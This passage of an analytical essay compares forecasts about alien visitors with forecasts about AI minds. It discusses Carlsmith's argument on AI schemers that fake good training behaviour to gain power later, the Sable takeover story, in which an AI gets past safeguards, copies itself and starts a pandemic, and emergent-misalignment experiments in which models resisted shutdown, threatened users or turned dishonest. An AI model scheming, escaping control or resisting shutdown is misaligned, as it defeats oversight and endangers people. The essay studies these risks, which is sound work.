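Vinding's own prior for visitors is 1%. He gives a 10% chance that some civilisation could have reached us by now, and a 10% chance that such a civilisation has a presence near Earth. To check the second figure, he asks how likely humans would be to keep probes near another planet with life if they could. His prior takes our evolutionary history as given, so it seems to exclude visitors that would have prevented us from evolving.

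### How the answer depends on dividing the possibilities

When critics said that 10% was too high for the fourth condition, Hanson replied that we don't know how aliens would behave. One of his readers argued that this ignorance supports the opposite conclusion, because if we have no idea what goals aliens have, any course of action that requires very specific goals should seem very unlikely. Ignorance justifies a probability near 50% only when a question has two possible answers, and a specific act is one of a vast number of possibilities, so its probability should be tiny.

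Both arguments lean on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works well for a die, whose six faces are physically alike. For the conduct of alien visitors, it gives a different answer for each way of listing what they might do:

| Possibilities, all equally likely | Chance that visitors are seen now and then |
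|---|---|
| They are seen now and then, or they are not | 1/2 |
| They hide, are seen now and then, or announce themselves | 1/3 |
| They hide, are seen now and then, or announce themselves in one of eight ways (to trade, to conquer, to teach and so on) | 1/10 |
| They hide, announce themselves, or are seen now and then in one of eight ways (as lights, as discs and so on) | 8/10 |
| They follow one of 1,000 detailed plans, only one of which involves being seen now and then | 1/1,000 |

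The aliens are the same in every row. The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose we know only that visitors appear at regular intervals of between one and 100 years. If every length of interval in that range is equally likely, the chance that they appear at least once a decade is 9 in 99, or 9%. But we could also describe the same visitors as appearing between 0.01 and 1 times a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of at least 0.1 appearances a year is 0.9 in 0.99, or 91%. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference in 1921, used examples like this to show that it can contradict itself. A version of the problem arose for the counting argument for shutdown avoidance when Thorstad divided Dreamland into many states.

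Ignorance alone therefore supports neither Hanson's 10% nor his reader's tiny number. The reader is right that a specific description can't be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. But "seen now and then without announcing themselves" is vague enough to cover many detailed plans. Adding the shape of the craft and the hour of the evening would make it more specific, but error and hoax would then have to explain those details too, so the details count against aliens only if the rival explanations predict them better.

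If we follow the reader and lower the fourth factor from 0.1 to 0.001, the product becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in a million. Evidence that is 10,000 times more likely with visitors than without would have raised Hanson's prior to about 50%, but it raises the new one only to about 1%. Hanson also gives a murder accusation a prior of one in a million, so by his own comparison, very good testimony could still make the hypothesis believable even at the lower figure.

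How one divides the possibilities also affects how strong the testimony seems. *Good if make prior after data instead of before* describes someone who first compares two possibilities, aliens and no aliens, and then splits each in two. Without aliens, people either are or are not prone to imagining evidence. With aliens, the aliens either leave indisputable evidence or allow only confusing, grainy videos. A critic of the essay puts the likelihood ratio at 9 to 1 with two possibilities and 1 to 1 with four, so someone who began with a 10% belief in aliens would end at 50% with two possibilities and stay at 10% with four.

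The four-way division does better because it makes the forecaster consider how rarely aliens would behave this way and how often people imagine things. The essay recommends looking at the evidence to see which categories matter, then asking what probability one would have given them beforehand. The critic objects that this lets people choose whatever categories suit them, and that a believer in alien visitors would choose different ones. He suggests using some of the data to choose the categories and the rest to test them. That would prevent people from tailoring categories to particular reports, though it wouldn't show how common the odder sort of alien is.

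Vinding's calculations show that the answer also depends on how the evidence is described. Starting from 1%, he finds that the chance of visitors falls to about 0.1% if nobody has ever seen a truly unusual object. If people do occasionally see such objects, his figures imply a rise to about 17%, because he thinks there would be only a 1.5% chance of this without visitors. But if the evidence is only *reports* of unusual objects, with no plainly visible visitors, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.4%. Error and hoax would almost certainly produce such reports anyway, and visitors would have had a 60% chance of being plainly visible.

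### Stories invented after the fact

Some critics could think of no goal that the visitors' conduct would serve, so Hanson supplied one. He added that because he had found some possible motives, he could see there must be many more. A newly invented motive should usually raise the probability of the conduct, but only a little.

We find the total probability of the conduct by multiplying, for each possible motive, the chance that visitors have it by the chance that it leads them to act this way, and then adding the results. Suppose a critic has put the total at 1 in 1,000 without considering visitors who seek status through brief displays. She now thinks that one visitor in 500 would have this aim, and that half of those would pursue it by showing themselves now and then. She should add 1 in 1,000, which doubles her estimate to 0.2%. To reach Hanson's 10%, she would need about a hundred separate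 motives that each add as much as this one.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine but less likely to be true. Hanson's story requires, among other things, that alien visitors are reluctant to kill us, expect us to defer to status, think brief glimpses are the way to gain that status, and persist when the method seems not to work. If each of these four conditions had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 1 in 16.

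People can also easily invent explanations for behaviour that nobody has reported. If people claimed that visitors came at night to repaint lighthouses, somebody could suggest that the visitors' religion honours beacons. The probabilities of all the ways visitors might behave must add up to 1, so being easy to explain cannot make every kind of behaviour more probable. An explanation is more credible if someone proposes it before knowing what the visitors do, because it could then turn out to be wrong.

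A story can make a large difference to someone who had a particular reason to think the conduct impossible. One of Hanson's readers had considered UFO accounts incoherent because they required visitors clumsy enough to crash their ships but clever enough never to be photographed clearly. He said Hanson's explanation raised his probability perhaps a hundredfold, though it remained well below 1%. That seems sensible, because the explanation removed his objection but gave him no new evidence of visitors.

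Some stories include an explanation of why the evidence for them is weak. Oneindia's *UFO sighting* argues that saying the evidence is weak because aliens are clever at hiding does not make aliens more likely, because it makes the evidence unspecific. If careful visitors would leave only blurry pictures, and a world without visitors would contain the same pictures, then the pictures don't change the odds. The article contrasts this with meteorites, which scientists accepted after several trustworthy witnesses brought in rocks made of unknown minerals.

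### Using a range of probabilities

A commenter on *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* thought it absurd to give a single probability of an alien presence, such as 1 in 100, when most of the considerations behind it are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The commenter preferred a 95% interval from 1 in a quadrillion to 1 in 2.

A range still yields a single number if one is willing to average over it. If we give equal weight to each order of magnitude in the range, the average is about 1.5%, which is higher than Vinding's prior. Nearly all of that average comes from the top of the range.

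People who defend imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments, each compatible with the evidence. They refuse to average these assignments and give them no weights, since weighting them equally would be the principle of indifference again. On this view, one thing is more probable than another only if it is more probable under every assignment in the set.

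Such a set of probabilities can still guide decisions. Suppose Hanson's fourth factor could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, and the others stay at 0.1. The prior for visitors then ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If a survey of the sky would be worth 100,000 with visitors here and nothing otherwise, its expected value is between 0.1 and 10. At every probability in the range, the survey is worth doing if it costs 0.05 and not worth doing if it costs 20. If it costs 1, the answer varies across the range, so the decision has to rest on other reasons.

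One objection is that people who bet reveal a single probability. Econlib (2021) records a bet in which Hanson paid the economist Bryan Caplan $10. Caplan must pay him $10,000, rising by 5% a year, if Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth in their lifetimes. Ignoring the effect of delay on the payment's value, Hanson gains on average if the chance that Caplan has to pay is above 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky staked $150,000 against $1,000 that no past UFO sighting would turn out, within five years, to have an origin that shattered his worldview. He gains on average if the chance of such a discovery is below 1 in 151.

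Neither bet requires an exact probability. Someone whose range is 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 could take Caplan's side, because the whole range is below 1 in 1,000. The bets are also about whether proof will appear, which is less likely than visitors being here.

A more serious problem is that the ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. Defenders of ranges accept this, but reply that vague limits are still more honest than a precise figure between them. Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn from evidence. After seeing evidence 10,000 times more likely if there were visitors than if there were none, the commenter would still have a range from about 1 in 100 billion to 99.99%. Forecasters therefore have to use something they know about the question to narrow the range from the start.

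Estimates of the fourth factor vary widely. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on the bet with Caplan, put the chance that intelligent life is visiting Earth at 1 in 100 and the chance that UFOs are alien spacecraft at 1 in 1,000, which implies about a one in ten chance that visitors, if present, account for the sightings. Vinding puts the chance of occasional visibility at three in ten, while Yudkowsky's argument implies a far smaller figure. Highly capable visitors would be unlikely to be seen by accident. They could have several motives for letting themselves be seen, but nobody has shown that such motives are common among visitors who hold back from expanding. Given this uncertainty, a range from 0.001 to 0.1 is more reasonable than either endpoint alone.

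## What ignorance about AI minds does and does not imply

People who agree that nobody can foresee what a very able AI would do still draw opposite conclusions. Cowen concludes that human extinction is a distant possibility, one among many. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Both conclusions need premises beyond our inability to predict what such an AI would do.

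### From ignorance to reassurance

Cowen made his argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Nobody at the start of printing, he points out, had any real idea of what it would bring, from the scientific revolution to the writings of Hitler. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term results of a radically new technology.
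2. AI is such a technology.
3. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely, including the one in which it kills everybody.
4. The stable world that most living Americans are used to will end anyway, so we can't choose to stay in it.
5. AI offers immense benefits, so we should go ahead.

He also warns that the longer people discuss the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how a greatly changed world would work.

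Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to stop worrying.

Alexander tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work. The first is that things very rarely kill off humanity, so we should assume a very low risk until somebody gives a strong argument for a higher one. Alexander answers that this depends on which past cases one counts. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced a less intelligent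 one, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second figure is weaker than it sounds, because an ancestral species can also disappear by gradually evolving into its successor. Still, the choice of cases affects the estimate so much that anyone who relies on a base rate has to defend that choice.

On the second reading, extinction has a 1% probability because it is only one of a hundred possible futures. This estimate again depends on how we divide the possibilities. Anyone could make the starship seem safer by inventing more things its crew might want, such as to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus. On the third reading, we should treat any unproven claim as having no chance of being true. Alexander compares this to doctors who said the new coronavirus didn't spread between people because there were no studies on whether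 it did.

Alexander himself put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He also offers a rule for total ignorance: give a statement such as "bloxors are greeblic" a probability of 50%. That rule has the same defect as the second reading, since it would give 50% each to the claims that the crew came mainly to study us, mainly to trade and mainly to kill us, which adds up to 150%. He is more convincing when he insists that anyone who gives a number must argue for it, but this applies to 50% as much as to 1%.

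Cowen's argument is stronger as a claim about how much a frightening argument should change our beliefs. Suppose someone starts with a 2% probability that AI will cause extinction and then hears a persuasive case for it. If people could construct a case that good in 99% of the worlds where AI is deadly and in 90% of those where it isn't, hearing it should raise her probability only to 2.2%. Similarly, bgarfinkel observes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks tend to be most concerned about the risks that are hardest to analyse. In the same post, bgarfinkel accepts that it is reasonable to put the chance of disaster at something like 10% on first hearing of some risks. Where analysis makes no progress, people may simply keep that first estimate.

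This version avoids the fallacy, but it doesn't make the risk small. Someone who started with an estimate of 20% would stay near 20%. It is also weaker against an argument whose steps people can check one at a time, for example with experiments on how training affects a model.

Cowen's fourth step, about choice, also has some merit. If stability is ending anyway, we should compare a future with AI to the other possible futures, which we are also ignorant about. But societies can develop AI faster or slower, and with more or less testing, and the fourth step doesn't help us choose among these options. Cowen favours work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to, and has funded some of it.

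### From unpredictable moves to a predictable end

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the chess argument to AI. They argue that as AI systems become smarter, it gets harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve whatever goal they are pursuing. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents the loss of control over superhuman AI as the one easy prediction about a future that is otherwise hard to imagine.

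As the Elo example showed, a large gap in ability does make the result of a chess game predictable. But in chess everybody knows what the destination is. "Whatever destination they are steering toward" leaves it open, so a forecast of extinction needs three more premises:

1. The superintelligence has a goal and keeps pursuing it.
2. That goal conflicts with human survival.
3. The superintelligence has a decisive advantage, so nobody can stop it.

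For the first premise, the book argues that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. Stockfish protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to call this wanting to win. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* objects that the book needs a stronger claim and barely argues for it. This claim is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. A system that was superintelligent only at answering questions honestly would be a counterexample. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses the book of building its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This objection is partly right. If intelligence includes skill at steering events, then a superintelligence steers events by definition, but whether the systems that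 companies build will be superintelligent in that sense is then an open question.

*Book Review* also argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. Its author later reposted the review with some evidence against his own position. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked models to grade transcripts. The models graded positively about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would do so. A preference against punishment would produce this pattern. But a preference within one task is very different from a goal pursued for years, and a model imitating a kind-hearted person would give the same grades.

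The second premise doesn't require a hostile AI. An agent with some quite different goal might still want the resources that people depend on, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals because evolution did. It favoured people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, devise tests and make changes, and no companies that had to sell useful products and obey the law. These differences weaken the analogy, but they don't show that the engineers will succeed. Tests may not reveal what a system would do once it no longer depends on its engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to relying on tests done on Earth when sending a spacecraft to Mars.

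On the third premise, the book compares a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Machines could think thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves in minutes and find strategies in sciences we don't yet understand. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap language models could read everything a more capable system writes and look for signs of malice. Developing new weapons might require slow experiments, especially if the system is only moderately superhuman. By then there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, and some might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, and that they might cooperate with one another and exclude people. This reply relies on the second premise, since it assumes that the other agents' goals also conflict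 with ours.

Chess partly supports Kraus here. The games at odds showed that a big enough handicap can reverse the forecast, and a new AI system would begin with a handicap because it would run on computers that other people own and can switch off.

Yudkowsky told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If that figure depended only on the three premises, each would need a probability of about 99.8%, given the ones before it. At 80% each, the combined probability is 51%, and at 50% each it is 12.5%. These figures cover one route to disaster, and people could also lose control in other ways, such as through many systems that each have modest goals. But the critics' objections make it very hard to defend 99.8% for even one premise.

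Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to take over. Kraus argues that if ability grows more gradually, people will observe many systems of nearly the same strength before anyone builds a superintelligence, and will know more about such minds than they do now. Kraus doesn't treat this as a reason to relax, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

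A person can take the danger seriously without accepting the book's whole argument. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety has become a thriving field, and its researchers broadly expect AI systems to match or exceed human intelligence soon if progress continues. Many people who joined the debate agreed with the basics of Yudkowsky's outlook, but many others did not.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

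If nobody knows which goal training will produce, one can still ask what most of the candidates have in common. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers this kind of argument for a particular danger. A schemer, in his sense, is an AI that understands how people are training it and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The simplest version of the argument is:

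1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the possible AIs that score well.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith sets out this strict version but prefers a hazier one, in which we should give scheming substantial probability because there seem to be many ways for it to arise. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained in a fairly standard way on long, varied tasks.

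Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which the same kind of argument wrongly predicts that a network will overfit, meaning that it will do well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Their network learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, so the number of ways to answer them all while getting the 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of those ways gets even half of the new sums right, so by the counting argument the network should overfit. In fact, such networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

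Networks that do badly on new examples are also easy to find. Researchers rewarded some networks for failing on new examples and got ones that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on the rest. Many of these were close to a network produced by ordinary training, which was right on 98.5% of new examples. So ordinary training avoids the bad networks even though many are nearby.

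Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely. Suppose 1,000 goals would make an AI scheme and ten would not, and all are compatible with good training scores. If each goal is equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99%. If training is 1,000 times more likely to produce each non-scheming goal than each scheming goal, the chance drops to about 9%. We therefore can't infer the chance of scheming from the number of goals without estimating how strongly training favours each kind.

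One response is that assigning a substantial probability to overfitting would have been sensible before anyone had trained large networks, and many experts did expect it. On this view, counting gives a starting estimate, which experiments have since corrected for overfitting but not yet for scheming. A second response is that scheming is harder to detect. A network that has overfitted does badly on new examples, whereas a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised. The success of networks on new examples is therefore good evidence that training doesn't select networks at random, but much weaker evidence that it avoids producing schemers.

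The two sides are closer than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay suggests. Belrose defends the title's "no evidence" as a fair description of a negligible amount of evidence. Carlsmith also thinks that the pressures of training matter more than the counting argument. For example, a schemer has to work out how good performance serves its long-term plans. This extra effort might lower its score, and developers could increase the disadvantage by putting it under time pressure. In his response to the essay, Carlsmith said it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming all failed, and that he expected experiments to be the most promising source of evidence.

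Belrose and Pope have a second argument, for readers who still think that goals can be counted. They deny that an AI must have a separate goal inside it that explains its behaviour. Imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. Belrose and Pope think that, as the system considers more plans, it is more likely to pick ones that exploit flaws in the scoring than to become ruthless about avoiding lawsuits. It might, for example, choose to clean the operating room for ever and never operate. The example is a reason to doubt that a component labelled "objective" will turn into a coherent aim. It is less reassuring about agents that developers train for months to do difficult tasks, because such training would remove behaviour this useless.

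Counting arguments can also make advanced AI seem like nothing to worry about. *Counting Arguments and AI* describes a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that no practical method could learn human-like intelligence from data, partly because even a 15-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. The essay answers that real problems aren't random, so methods that work on one often work on others. Anyone who accepts this answer has the same reason to distrust arguments that only count the goals an AI could have.

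### Whether the forecasters are consistent

Someone can consistently call an alien's behaviour unpredictable and still forecast an AI's, because the evidence differs. People build AI systems, train them on human writing and can test copies of them, while natural selection probably shaped any aliens, who may also have had millions of years to change. Without such a difference in evidence, it would be inconsistent to be much more confident in one of two equally detailed forecasts about equally unfamiliar minds.

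Yudkowsky reasons about aliens and superintelligence in the same way. He doesn't claim to know what aliens want, but he is sure that few goals would lead visitors to show themselves only now and then. He also doesn't claim to know which goal a superintelligence would have, but he argues that nearly all the candidates would be fatal to us. His confidence is similar in the two cases. He had to be at least 99.3% sure of winning his UFO bet to expect to break even, and he gave the journalist a figure of 99.5% for AI.

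The alien forecast is easier to defend than the AI forecast, however, because it rules out only one rather peculiar behaviour, while the AI forecast requires the same outcome whatever the AI's goal turns out to be. Vinding objected that Yudkowsky's list of alien motives left several out. The same objection is more damaging to the AI forecast, because any likely goal that leaves people alive counts against it. Yudkowsky can answer that human survival is itself a peculiar outcome, which few goals would happen to produce. That is another counting argument, and it needs an estimate of which goals training favours.

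Hanson has argued since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that a single AI project is unlikely to leap far ahead of everyone else. This argument is consistent with his modesty about aliens because it depends on how innovation spreads through an economy and hardly at all on what the AI would want. It would be less consistent to rely on an AI misbehaving in ways its owners would notice, because that requires predicting how the AI would behave. One participant in the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that software firms mostly fix faults whose effect on revenue they can measure, and does not expect a hostile superintelligence to reduce revenue before it has taken over.

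If Hanson treated a four-step story about an AI takeover as he treated his four conditions for alien visitors, he would again get a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. To argue for a lower figure, he would have to show that we know more about AI than about aliens. He could not call the story too detailed to consider, because his alien story is at least as detailed.

Cowen has the most trouble with the test. In his 2023 essay he says that nobody can foresee the medium-term results of such a technology, but he also foresees immense benefits, a longer period of American dominance and no prospect of international cooperation. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a blog post about one of his talks, says that human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5% a year. After 30 years, that would make an economy roughly 16%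 larger than it would otherwise be. Cowen answered "Not much" when he was asked that same year what could stop or greatly slow the advance of AI.

He can defend some of this. Bottlenecks are facts about hospitals, offices and regulators, so a forecast based on them doesn't require knowledge of AI minds. But it assumes that those minds won't do anything drastic. A forecast of 2.5% leaves little room for either extinction or explosive growth, and a radical agnostic can't justify assuming that neither will happen.

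Cowen has also challenged people who fear AI to trade on their fears. According to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, he reasons that signs of a coming disaster should affect markets before the disaster arrives. The article replies that insurers and investors struggle to price dangers this new and poorly understood, which is close to what Cowen himself said in 2023. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, adds that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid well. Trading can test a forecast of gradually worsening harm, but not one in which a superintelligence gives no sign of its intentions until it strikes. That kind of forecast also gives everyone else very little to check.

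### Which forecasts ignorance weakens

When we know very little about AI minds, detailed scenarios are the least reliable forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters to a story about an AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, runs that copy unobserved, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent, invents microscopic factories, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space. If each of these nine steps had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 39% chance. At 80% each, it would have a 13% chance. They tell the story to make the threat concrete, so its improbability doesn't refute their argument. But readers may overestimate its probability because it is vivid, as with Hanson's story about the visitors.

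Ignorance about AI minds weakens the forecast that people will somehow lose control of AI less, because that forecast covers every route to losing control, including Sable's. It still weakens the forecast somewhat, since the outcome depends on what AI systems will want. Forecasts of ability depend even less on what the systems will want. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responds to the psychologist's complaint that intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point such systems will exceed us. He could be wrong about the trend, but his forecast doesn't depend on judging the character of an unfamiliar mind. For the same reason, he can't use the trend to predict what such systems would do.

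The claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence is the one least weakened by our ignorance about AI minds, because it is itself a claim of ignorance. But it gives no probability of disaster, and it is true of many other things. *My thoughts on AI safety* points out that one can argue for unforeseen catastrophe from synthetic biology, social media or video games, and that universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have doomed humanity to dwindle away. Anyone who thinks the missing guarantee matters more for AI than for video games has to point to something particular about AI, such as companies' attempts to build systems that make plans and carry them out.

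## How well the behaviour of present AI models has been predicted

Millions of people use AI models, so forecasts of how these models behave can soon be checked. Ordinary users forecast from experience, researchers from what they know of the training, statisticians from samples, and theorists from general claims about agents. Their record is evidence about predicting minds very unlike our own only to the extent that present models are unlike us.

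### How human-like the models are

Language models learn from human writing, which is one reason to expect them to inherit some human aims. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) go further and argue that an AI assistant is something like a character in a story. The first phase of training teaches the underlying network a huge range of characters, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier chatbots. Later training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant, and refines its traits. On this account, it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network. If so, imagining oneself in the other's place should work fairly well for predicting an AI assistant, though it works badly for an octopus.

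The three authors work for Anthropic, and much of their evidence comes from its Claude models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Further evidence comes from the internal activity of several models, in which researchers found a direction that corresponds to being the Assistant. This direction already exists before the later training, when it represents helpful, professional human characters.

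Some errors don't fit this picture well. Models capable of advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the r's in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its working notes, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and corrected itself. Certain strings of apparent gibberish can also make a model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

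Marks and colleagues reply that a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it, and that the Assistant likewise miscounts letters because the network can't count them. They conclude that their model predicts human-like intentions, and that the network's abilities limit how well the Assistant carries them out. This is a fair reply, but it means nobody could have foreseen these mistakes by thinking about the character. The account is more useful for predicting what kind of thing an assistant will try to do than whether it will succeed.

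Models can also reach ordinary answers in unusual ways. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model can acquire another model's preference for an animal, such as owls, by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote. Human behaviour doesn't help to predict this, because people don't acquire such preferences from reading numbers. Asking what sort of character would write those numbers doesn't help either.

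It is also unclear whether the network has goals apart from those of the Assistant character. At one extreme, some people think the network is an agent with alien goals that uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network has no goals and merely runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that fits neither extreme neatly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model gave an 88% probability to the side of the coin that led to the harmless task, and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the experiment, the same network before its later training typically gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice.

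They are unsure how complete their account is, and think it could become less accurate as companies do more of the later training, though they saw no sign of this during 2025. If they are even roughly right, present models are easier to predict than an alien would be, because the models learned their apparent aims and manners from people.

### What ordinary users expect

People generalise when they judge one another's abilities, assuming, for example, that a colleague who can solve differential equations can also add up a restaurant bill. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this with language models. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their beliefs about where else a model would succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. These changes were consistent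 enough for a computer to predict, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

A stronger model can be less useful to people than a weaker one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weak model can answer 50 of 100 questions. Its failures are obvious, so people use it for only 40 questions, and it gets 38 of those right. A stronger model can answer 80 of the 100. It impresses people, so they use it for 90 questions, and it gets 76 right. If each right answer adds 1 to a model's value to its users and each wrong answer subtracts 5, the weak model's value is 38 − 10 = 28 and the stronger model's is 76 − 70 = 6.

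GPT-4's successors make fewer simple mistakes, but a higher average score doesn't remove the mismatch between how people generalise about a model's abilities and where it fails. People will go on trusting models in the wrong places as long as a model can do something hard and still fail at something that looks easier.

### What researchers expect training to do

Researchers choose what a model learns from, which gives them an advantage over users in predicting its behaviour, but a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues suggested that this advantage is limited. They further trained existing language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a desire to harm people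 or take over the world. The effect, now called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues mixed their real results into a long list of possible ones and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Their surprise is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, since people can be surprised by something they never tried to predict.

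Later experiments produced the effect with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one narrowly trained on each of medical, financial and sports data. Each model gave 1,344 answers to questions outside the subject of its training. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Anyone who knew the results of the first experiment could have predicted some effect, but not its size.

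Ye and colleagues tested whether experts can foresee when training examples that look ordinary will change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Their computer search found 6,575 small sets of examples that do this. The sets produce eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One set consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

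They then showed a selection of 64 sets to 25 machine-learning researchers, who had to choose which of the eight behaviours each set would cause. Four researchers failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 guesses, typically spending two to three minutes on each, and 63% were right. This is a poor result, because most of the sets caused several of the behaviours and a random guess would have been right half the time. If only the behaviour each set was designed to cause counts as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

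An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than the researchers on the same sets, with 86% right by the generous count and 57% by the strict one. The strict count is the better comparison, and the model did much better by that count too. The generous count is misleading because about two-thirds of the sets increased resistance to shutdown, and the model usually gave that answer when it missed the intended one. A person who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have been right about 67% of the time and would have beaten the researchers.

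The search deliberately looked for sets whose effects were difficult to guess. The researchers scored 24 percentage points above chance when three AI models had all identified the intended behaviour, but only 5 points above chance when none had. Most ordinary training presumably has more predictable effects, but surprises also occur outside experiments. Ye and colleagues mention that examples meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest.

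Researchers have since offered several explanations of emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues suggest that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would produce the training examples. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. This explains why calling the code educational removes the effect, because a helpful teacher might well write it. Researchers found supporting evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity becomes stronger in the misaligned versions and also appears when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters. They could increase or reduce the misaligned answers by strengthening or suppressing this pattern.

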